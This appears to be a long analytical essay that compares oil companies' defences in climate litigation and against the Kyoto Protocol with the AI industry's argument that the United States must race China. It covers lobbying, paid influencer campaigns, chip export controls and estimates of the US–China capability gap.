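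Alsup dismissed the suit without answering the question. The Supreme Court had already held that the Clean Air Act, which gives the Environmental Protection Agency power over greenhouse gases, ruled out federal nuisance claims over emissions in the United States. The cities' suit also covered fuel burned abroad, which Alsup thought the elected branches should deal with. LSU Law's *Judge dismisses City of Oakland climate case based on nuisance* (2018) reproduces his closing passage, which describes both the causes of warming and the benefits of fossil fuels as worldwide.

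The cities' lawyer told Judge Alsup that promoting phony science was only a "plus factor", and that selling fuel while knowing its effect on the climate was enough to make a company liable. That would cover anyone who had sold petrol with that knowledge in recent decades, including many small firms. The argument from consumer demand works well against such a broad claim, but less well against a claim that companies deceived their customers, because a company cannot easily rely on customers' choices after misleading them about what they were choosing.

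Even if everyone benefited from fossil fuels, the companies that sold them may still owe damages. People benefit from paper, but a paper mill that poisons a river may still owe money to the town downstream. If the mill raises its prices to cover the cost, its customers pay part of it. Damages against an oil company could work the same way, so holding the company liable need not let users off. But it could be unfair to make people who buy petrol today pay for fuel that others burned fifty years ago.

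In *City of Oakland v. BP PLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit appeals court set aside Alsup's judgment. The cities had sued under California law, and Judge Ikuta wrote for the court that their nuisance claim did not belong in federal court merely because it concerned global warming. The court sent the case back to determine whether there was another ground for federal jurisdiction. In November 2023 the same court confirmed the case's return to the California courts, according to Climate Case Chart. The suit was still in its early stages in January 2026, when a California appeals court ruled that the cities and several counties could also pursue the fuel company Citgo, as reported in Legal Newsline's *Citgo can’t escape SF, Oakland, CA counties’ climate ‘disinfo’ lawsuit*.

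### China, India and the treaty that was "not global"

A third defence accepts that emissions do harm but objects to cutting them unless other countries cut theirs too. American industry made this case against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries but not for China, India and other developing countries. Trade groups for oil, coal, cars and other industries paid for an advertising campaign, budgeted at about $13 million, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

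The advertising campaign began in September 1997, so it cannot explain the US Senate's vote that July. The Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that bound rich countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period, or any that would seriously harm the American economy. Industry groups had been lobbying on climate for years by then, but many senators, including supporters of climate action, had their own reasons to want China in the treaty.

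Byrd–Hagel was not binding, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. President Clinton's administration signed Kyoto in 1998 and never submitted it for a vote. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would harm the economy. Briefing notes for a State Department official's meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, attributed his decision partly to the group's advice. The notes are unusually direct evidence of influence, though the official may also have wanted to flatter the group.

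Some in the industry made contradictory arguments about emissions limits for developing countries. In October 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, urged developing countries in a speech in Beijing not to accept limits that would slow their growth. Meanwhile, American audiences were hearing that the Kyoto Protocol was unfair because those same countries would have no limits.

The logic is that of free riding, where everyone wants a shared benefit but would prefer someone else to pay for it. Suppose ten identical countries share the damage from warming equally. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $100 and prevents $200 of damage, $20 of it in each country. A country that cuts one tonne alone pays $100 for a $20 benefit, so it loses $80. If all ten cut one tonne each, every country pays $100 and avoids $200 of damage, so each gains $100. But a country would gain even more if only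 the other nine made cuts, because it would avoid $180 of damage and pay nothing.

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. China produced about 14 percent of the world's carbon dioxide in 1997 and now produces nearly a third. When one country tightens its rules, some factories may also move to countries with weaker ones, taking their emissions with them. Economic models usually estimate that this leakage cancels between 5 and 30 percent of the first country's reduction.

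But the example supports a deal in which everyone acts, and gives no reason to prefer a world in which nobody does. Even a country that acts alone prevents $200 of damage at a cost of $100, though most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Whether it should act depends on what it owes them. The United States has emitted roughly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, against about 15 percent for China, and the average American still emits about seven times as much as the average Indian. In 1992 the Senate had approved a treaty that called on rich countries to take the lead.

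A carbon tariff is one way to discourage free riding. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and some other goods for the emissions from making them, at a price tied to what European producers pay. This reduces what a steelmaker gains by moving abroad, and gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the money. But the tariff doesn't cover most emissions, such as those from a Chinese power plant that supplies Chinese homes. India and China also object to it as protectionism.

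The Paris Agreement of 2015 was meant to solve the problem by including every country. Each submits its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, but nothing in the agreement forces a country to meet its target. China and India made pledges, which removed the exemption that had turned the Senate against the Kyoto Protocol. Trump still used much the same argument when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, complaining that China could go on increasing its emissions for years. He was right about that, since China had promised only that its emissions would peak by around 2030. The United States rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026.

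China's record now supports both sides. It makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, far more than any other country. Its cheap panels have made it less expensive for other countries to cut emissions, so it is no longer plausible that China would do nothing if the United States showed restraint. Yet that year China also began building more coal capacity than in any year for almost a decade. In 2025 it promised to cut emissions 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, which many climate researchers consider too little.

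The argument about foreign rivals has lasted because its premise is partly true, is easy to grasp and appeals to people's sense of fairness. It has helped keep the United States out of binding climate commitments for almost thirty years, although cost, party politics and the influence of coal and oil states would probably have made ratification difficult anyway. AI developers now make a related argument about China.

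### A global problem before local juries

In court, the fact that climate change is global has helped oil companies more than any argument about who demanded the fuel. Judges have disagreed about whether a state or city may seek damages for a harm that the whole world contributes to.

| Case | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, federal appeals court, 2021 | Suit dismissed | Worldwide emissions are a matter for federal law and foreign policy |
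| Honolulu, Hawaii Supreme Court, 2023 | Suit may proceed | The claim concerns deceptive marketing |
| Boulder, Colorado Supreme Court, 2025 | Suit may proceed | A large damages award is not the same as regulation |
| Three suits by local governments, Maryland Supreme Court, 2026 | Suits dismissed | State law cannot regulate conduct around the world |
| New York's climate superfund law, two federal trial courts, 2026 | Law struck down | Federal law overrides it |

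The New York law would have made large fossil fuel producers pay $75 billion towards the cost of adapting to climate change. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* reports that in September 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel called climate change a "uniquely international problem" and held that the law intruded on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. This resembles the political argument about China and India, but the judge used it to decide which government may act, so a judge can accept it and still believe that the companies deserve to pay.

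The US Supreme Court is now considering the question in *Suncor v. Boulder*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, alleging that the companies hid what they knew about the climate and left taxpayers to pay for floods, wildfires and drought. *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (Colorado Politics, 2026) quotes a Colorado justice who dissented from letting the suit proceed, predicting "regulatory chaos" if every local government could bring one.

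The companies made the same point when the Supreme Court heard Boulder's climate case on October 5, 2026. Their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, said that about 90,000 municipalities could make national and international energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the suit would not regulate emissions but would make the companies bear part of the cost of their business. Even some liberal justices asked whether damages for deceptive marketing would in practice have the same effect as an order to cut emissions.

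This point is difficult for Boulder because damages high enough to cover a serious share of the harm will probably raise the price of fuel and reduce its use everywhere. But as the Colorado court replied, many ordinary liability suits change how an industry behaves, and Congress has not barred all of them.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the Supreme Court's review "premature" because the Boulder case has not yet gone to trial, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, so the court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The decision was still pending on November 20, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026).

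Other suits have continued in the meantime. Grist's *As Climate Lawsuits Advance, the Oil Industry Enters ‘Panic Mode’* counts nearly 40 pending across the country. At least five have reached discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Leaked and disclosed papers weakened the cigarette makers' defence more than anything else did, so oil companies have good reason to want these cases dismissed before then. One suit accuses oil companies of wrongful death over a woman who died in the 2021 heatwave in Washington state. *Oil Giants Lose Bid to Kill Multnomah County’s $51 Billion Climate Lawsuit* (Megaw, 2026) reports that an Oregon judge rejected most of the industry's attempts to end that county's suit in November 2026.

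The industry has also sought protection from legislatures. Grist reports that Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana have recently passed laws shielding fossil fuel companies from suits over greenhouse gases, and that the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, made stopping "extreme climate liability policy" a priority for 2026. A broad ruling for the companies in *Suncor* could end more than two dozen suits nationwide before any jury hears what the companies knew or has to answer Alsup's question about the people who bought the fuel.

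## How did beating China become a defence of fast AI development?

American industry attacked the Kyoto Protocol because it left China free to pollute. AI developers also point to China, and their "race argument" is that the United States must develop advanced AI fast, and with few restraints, because China will otherwise develop it first. This claim is stronger than the objection to Kyoto. A country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good, despite bearing the whole cost, but if the race argument is right, an American developer that slows down alone makes the world more dangerous.

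### A defence against antitrust and privacy law

The argument that the US must beat China in AI is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned at a hearing that losing leadership in AI to China or Russia could have grave implications for national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Technology companies soon began using it too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, traced the argument's early history in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023).

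When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April 2018, a press photographer captured his notes. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also argued that requiring people's consent for facial recognition could let Chinese competitors pull ahead. A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Americans who worried about the power of technology companies should remember that China would not break up its own.

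Lobbyists then made the case more systematically. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House endangered national security, partly because a limit on acquisitions would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill because the country was in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI".

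These disputes were about market power and personal data, not catastrophic risks from AI, so companies had already made the argument about China before critics began to accuse them of endangering the public. That argument had an obvious weakness. President Biden's 2021 order on competition stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, and China itself fined Alibaba and Tencent in a crackdown on its own technology giants.

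The same fear of China could also support action against big companies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead within a decade if it did not act. Its report also described the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies as a threat to American competitiveness. According to AI Now, later proposals dealt with that concern only superficially. Schmidt later chaired the commission's private successor, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI.

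*Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The piece also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that policymakers in Washington tended to favour regulating AI until he brought up China, after which they agreed that "we need to beat the Chinese". Andreessen had money at stake and was judging his own persuasiveness, but lobbyists would be unlikely to keep raising China if they thought it made no difference.

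### Six Senate hearings

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI executives before Congress to discuss the technology itself. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Most of the statements were about three lines long.

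Leach found that senators adopted three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed. These were that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were doing necessary work that promoted the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism". William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to balance the dangers of misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted to promote AI that would strengthen open societies.

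AI nationalism is broader than the race argument. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, told the senators not to copy China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. He used China as an example of bad government, and his point would hold even if China were far behind in AI.

The analysis shows that executives and senators talked about AI in similar ways, but it cannot show that the senators learned this from the executives. Cruz, for example, had been worrying about China since 2016. Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme came up. Leach also writes that ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, but the study lists 21 names. Eight of these people worked for technology companies, and five more were academics, researchers or former employees with some connection to the industry.

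Leach sees a contradiction in the testimony, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation might stunt it. The race argument could reconcile these claims, since AI could be unstoppable worldwide while America could still easily lose its lead.

### From licences to "Winning the Race"

At the first of those hearings, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems. On March 13, 2025, OpenAI asked for something very different in its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, which its vice president for global affairs signed (Lehane, 2025).

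The submission warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. As evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, it cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. Lehane then used the competition with China to support nearly everything OpenAI wanted:

- Preemption. States had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and they could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had already vetoed.
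- Copyright. Chinese developers probably had access to the same books and articles and were unlikely to respect the owners' rights. Stopping American companies from training on them would therefore mean "forfeiting our AI lead".
- Infrastructure and government business. The country needed more energy and data centres to compete with China's state-directed resources, and its agencies needed to adopt AI faster.

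OpenAI also appealed to liberty. Lehane wrote of a "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He described both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to this freedom. Listing them together made American regulation look like a milder version of Chinese rule.

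In May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "Winning the AI Race", which Cruz chaired. He said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though a licensing agency would have required roughly that. DeepSeek's success may have changed his mind. He was also addressing a Congress and a White House that had become much less interested in regulation.

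The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. The plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win, and said private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as Roll Call reports. It also addressed some dangers, calling for more research into how AI systems work and for tests of the national security risks of advanced models.

OpenAI got much of the language it wanted, but it probably deserves little of the credit, because Trump had already made global dominance in AI official policy in January. OpenAI began its submission by quoting his order. By January 2026, talk of the race was so common that Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, worried that "we just keep saying it" without asking what the strategy was.

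### The argument in four premises

Most speakers give only part of the argument. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive economic and military power to the country that leads in it.
2. China is close behind and will not stop, whatever the United States does.
3. Restraints on American developers cost speed, and so could cost the country its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of developing AI fast.

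Therefore the United States should develop advanced AI fast and with few restraints.

The argument depends on all four premises. If AI gave no decisive power, finishing second would be an ordinary commercial setback. If China were far behind, or willing to slow down too, the United States could wait without falling behind.

Speakers tend to say little about the third premise, although it is the one that connects China to any particular law. Breaking up Facebook, paying authors and testing a model for dangerous abilities would slow American developers to different degrees, and some restraints might hardly slow them at all. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but each policy justified by it still needs to be evaluated on its merits.

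The fourth premise compares two dangers, so a developer who accepts it can believe that both are serious. Suppose a safety rule would lower the chance of an AI disaster by two percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by five. Dropping the rule would make sense only if a Chinese lead were more than two-fifths as bad as the disaster. If the rule raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only half a point, dropping it would make sense only if that lead were more than four times as bad as the disaster. A developer could therefore reject the first rule and accept the second while fearing a Chinese lead equally in both cases.

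### One race, many requests

People who agree that the United States is in a race draw very different conclusions from it.

| Use of the argument | What its supporters want | Who has used it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Against regulation | Few rules, and federal law that overrides state laws | OpenAI in 2025, Andreessen, the Trump administration |
| For subsidy and power plants | Public investment, faster permits, more energy | OpenAI, Republicans from coal states, and the Biden administration with conditions |
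| For limits on chip exports | Keeping the most advanced chips out of China | Many Democrats, some Republicans, Anthropic |
| Against limits on chip exports | A world that runs on American chips | Nvidia, and the Trump administration for some chips |
| For caution behind a protected lead | Chip controls that buy time for safety work | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |

In a second account, from 2025, the AI Now Institute says that companies had mainly invoked China to keep regulators away, but by then were also invoking it to seek the government's help. Biden's officials had supported more data centres on conditions such as the use of clean energy, and Trump's officials dropped those conditions. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that keeping the lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", and welcomed federal efforts to simplify state-by-state processes that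 delayed energy projects.

This gave the coal industry's allies an argument for coal. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said the United States was close to losing the AI race because China was building new coal plants, and he called for more American coal to power data centres. He could make this case without arguing that coal was clean or cheap.

Chip exports divide people who otherwise agree about the race. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Trump administration of giving away America's advantage by letting China buy certain less advanced chips. His bill would restrict sales of the most advanced chips. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, backed a bill that would require some chips to include location verification, to make them harder for smugglers to divert. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train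 AI, stood to lose a huge market and objected to broad export limits.

Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that one theory of how to stay ahead is to stop China from developing the technology, and the other is to make it depend on American products. The second theory has some logic, since every chip Nvidia sells in China is a lost sale for its Chinese rival Huawei. But if China is close behind and its victory would be a disaster, selling it the means to catch up is a serious risk. A company that uses the race to argue against safety laws while asking to sell chips to China gives people good reason to doubt that it fears a Chinese lead very much.

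Amodei uses the race in nearly the opposite way. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully. He accepts that AI confers great power and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But he is willing to use up at least part of the American lead, whereas OpenAI's 2025 submission treated any loss of it as a defeat. His approach also suits Anthropic, which buys chips rather than selling them. He has since called for pacing the development of the most advanced systems.

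### Team USA, at $5,000 a video

In August 2025 wealthy supporters of the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. In its opening statement, reported by Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One of its affiliates later ran an advertisement praising a Republican congressional candidate in Texas for supporting technology investment that would "defeat China". The advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

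The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. In spring 2026 the reporter Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that it had been paying for social media posts. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises her account of the campaign's two phases. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies asked influencers to warn followers about China, for instance while cooking or looking after their children.

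The Russian news site The Insider reports in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* that the agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. In a sample script, the speaker said she had just learned that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. If China succeeded, it might get her and her children's personal data and take jobs that belonged in America. The script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The newsletter *The Influence Machine* reports that the campaign sought influencers with "left-of-center" audiences, especially women who posted about lifestyle and family.

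The script barely resembles the case executives make in Washington. It presents a Chinese lead in AI as a threat to the viewer's children and job, and it doesn't mention military power or the risks of moving fast. It also omits that American companies collect people's data and that American AI might replace some of their jobs.

Viewers often could not tell who was behind the message. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled her April 1 post as an advertisement but did not at first name the sponsor. She later added that she was proud to work with Build American AI. A mother in her kitchen sounds less self-interested than a technology company, and Philip Morris had wanted "a variety of voices" for much the same reason. Some influencers turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China. WIRED's information came from an employee of one marketing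 agency and from influencers who had received offers, so it is better evidence of what the campaign wanted people to say than of how many said it.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir, a data company that works for the US military, also denied funding them. Both denials cover only the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given Leading the Future $25 million, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was also a donor. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million.

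Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, contradicted OpenAI's account. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message from May 2026 in which he wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the people who ran Leading the Future rather than with him. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that OpenAI had never given money to any part of the network. Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman's personal donation, but he would have been well placed to know who his funders were.

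OpenAI's spokeswoman added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either. But Leading the Future funds the nonprofit, so their money may have reached it indirectly. Lehane, who signed OpenAI's submission to the White House, advised on setting up the network, though OpenAI says he is no longer involved.

Posts that were probably paid for have also promoted the sale of chips to China. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by a watchdog group, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles favourable to the AI industry. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Another campaign promoted an article that said selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was a move "to ensure American AI dominance". The investigation inferred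 the payments from tracking links connected to a marketing firm, which declined to comment. It is unclear who paid for the posts about chips.

### Blaming a rival instead of the customer

When AI companies cite the race with China, they shift the blame for a dangerous technology onto a foreign government, much as cigarette makers used freedom of choice to shift the blame for lung cancer onto smokers. They argue that China's ambitions leave American developers no responsible way to slow down.

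A company that blames a rival can admit much more about the dangers of its own product. When a cigarette maker conceded that smoking was deadly and addictive, it invited the question of why it had told smokers otherwise. An AI executive can call his product extremely dangerous and give that as a reason to hurry, because the more powerful AI becomes, the worse it would be for China to have it first. Altman told senators in 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he could oppose prior approval in 2025 without retracting that statement.

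Internal documents like those that hurt the cigarette makers might add little to what AI developers' leaders have already said in public. They would be more damaging if they showed that executives privately thought China was far behind, or that a safety measure they opposed as too slow would have delayed them by only a few days.

The two defences also rest on different kinds of evidence. Rose Cipollone's jury could hear from her and her husband about what she had known and why she kept smoking. No court or committee can question China's leaders about what they would do if American companies slowed down, so the central claim about China's intentions is hard to prove or disprove. A developer who relies on it is asking the public to accept a serious risk based on a guess about a secretive government.

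The drawback of the race argument for AI companies is that it gives the state a reason to intervene in their business, whereas cigarette makers invoked their customers' freedom of choice to argue that the state should stay out. If a developer calls its work vital to national security, the government has a reason to decide who may buy its products or to demand that it work for the military. Nvidia has already had to lobby against export limits that others justified by the need to beat China.

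## Does the race with China justify going fast?

Some of the race argument's four premises are better supported than others. There is good evidence that China is close behind, but much weaker evidence that safety rules would let it overtake.

### Is there anything to win?

The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such end point, and that a country in front cannot stay far ahead because knowledge leaks. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. But the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson write that the United States could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer China,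 cripple its research or threaten it into submission, but few politicians who talk about winning propose any of these openly.

People who expect AI to become far more powerful think a lead could last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could disable its rivals' defences with little loss to itself. Once AI systems do most AI research, each improvement would speed up the next, so even a small lead would keep growing. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that during such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

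Arbel and Tokson answer that returns on new technology usually diminish, that a shortage of hardware and electricity would still limit growth, and that China would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right, but nobody has seen AI self-improvement from start to finish, so it is hard to rule out that a lead of a few months would matter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that self-improvement is already beginning, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

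### Is China racing to the same goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him and largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they say China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the US government has consistently raced, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

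Chinese companies are openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year. Mythos's potential for cyberattacks had alarmed the White House. Xi Jinping gave his biggest speech on AI yet that summer, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips to get them to use Chinese ones.

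These are signs that China wants a strong AI industry, but not necessarily that it wants to reach superintelligence first. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". In his account, which rests mostly on personal conversations, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models a year or two behind America's and try to win by putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons.

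A country that follows the leader closely may still reach superintelligence without having set out to build it. China's progress could therefore be dangerous even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about its intentions, and he accepts that AI may reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But a follower is less likely than a determined rival to rush ahead when the leader slows down. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could change this by convincing China that it has to race too.

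### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, relies mainly on the research group Epoch, which finds an average gap of about seven months. Epoch counts from a model's public release. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. According to CFR, a foreign policy think tank, a joint US and British government assessment put Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

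Some estimates of the gap are much lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months and points to the popularity of Chinese models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), cites a ranking based on users' votes, where the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But popularity depends partly on price, and people comparing two chat answers may not notice a difference that would matter in a difficult programming or hacking task.

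China's labs do well for how little computing power they have. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. It credits distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers, with cutting that lag by 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

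ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which cyclists use for riding in the leader's slipstream, because distillation is only one way to benefit from American work. Chinese labs can also copy methods that others have proven, buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The evidence is thin, as the newsletter acknowledges, and American labs have an interest in attributing Chinese success to copying. Chinese labs have also made important discoveries, especially in efficiency, that American labs then used.

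The US government and American AI labs have recently made it harder for Chinese labs to follow them. Hindustan Times reports that rented computers abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. New US rules make it much harder to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, and Tencent's president has admitted that the company will train its models more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says this may have cut the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on another model's output, by 90 to 99 percent. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the restriction, and they can still see much of the code that a model writes.

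The chip controls may not work for long. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That would make China less dependent on American chips, but it might still not have enough good ones, since Chinese companies could hold a large share of the market just because few foreign chips are available.

### What would a slowdown cost?

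Suppose the United States leads China by 6.5 months, and US labs run at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China keeps its full pace, it makes 12 months' worth, and the lead shrinks to half a month. But suppose half of China's pace depends on following American work, and that half slows as much as the US labs do. China then runs at three-quarters of its usual speed and makes nine months' worth of progress, which leaves the United States 3.5 months ahead.

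The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, US labs make six months' worth of progress during the year.

| Starting lead | What happens in China | Chinese progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Keeps its full pace | 12 months | 0.5 months |
| 6.5 months | Half its pace depends on following, and slows at once | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| 6.5 months | The same, but it slows only after six months | 10.5 months | 2 months |
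| 2.5 months | Half its pace depends on following, and slows at once | 9 months | China ahead by 0.5 months |
| 13.5 months | Cannot follow at all, and keeps its full pace | 12 months | 7.5 months |

Nobody has measured how much of China's pace depends on following American labs. IFP estimates how many months China has gained from distillation so far, but not what share of its monthly progress would disappear if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs could also keep learning for a while from models that American companies have already released, as the third row assumes.

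The last row shows what might happen if controls had cut China off completely. China's progress would then not depend on American progress, so an American slowdown would not slow it at all, but the United States would still finish with the largest lead in the table. That lead would take time to build, since China would fall behind only gradually.

A Chinese breakthrough or looser controls on chip exports could overturn the more hopeful results. Self-improving AI could too, because a month's work next year might then produce several times as much progress as a month's work does now. A lab slightly ahead when this began could pull away from one that had chosen to slow down.

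How much of their lead American labs would lose also depends on how they slow down. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so giving up some compute sets labs back relatively little. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, and American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. Longer safety testing before release would not slow research, and it would give Chinese labs fewer new models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. Delaying releases would do less to reduce the dangers of models that a company already uses internally.

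### Do safety rules cost much speed?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Whether this is a good argument against a safety law depends on how long the law would delay American AI development.

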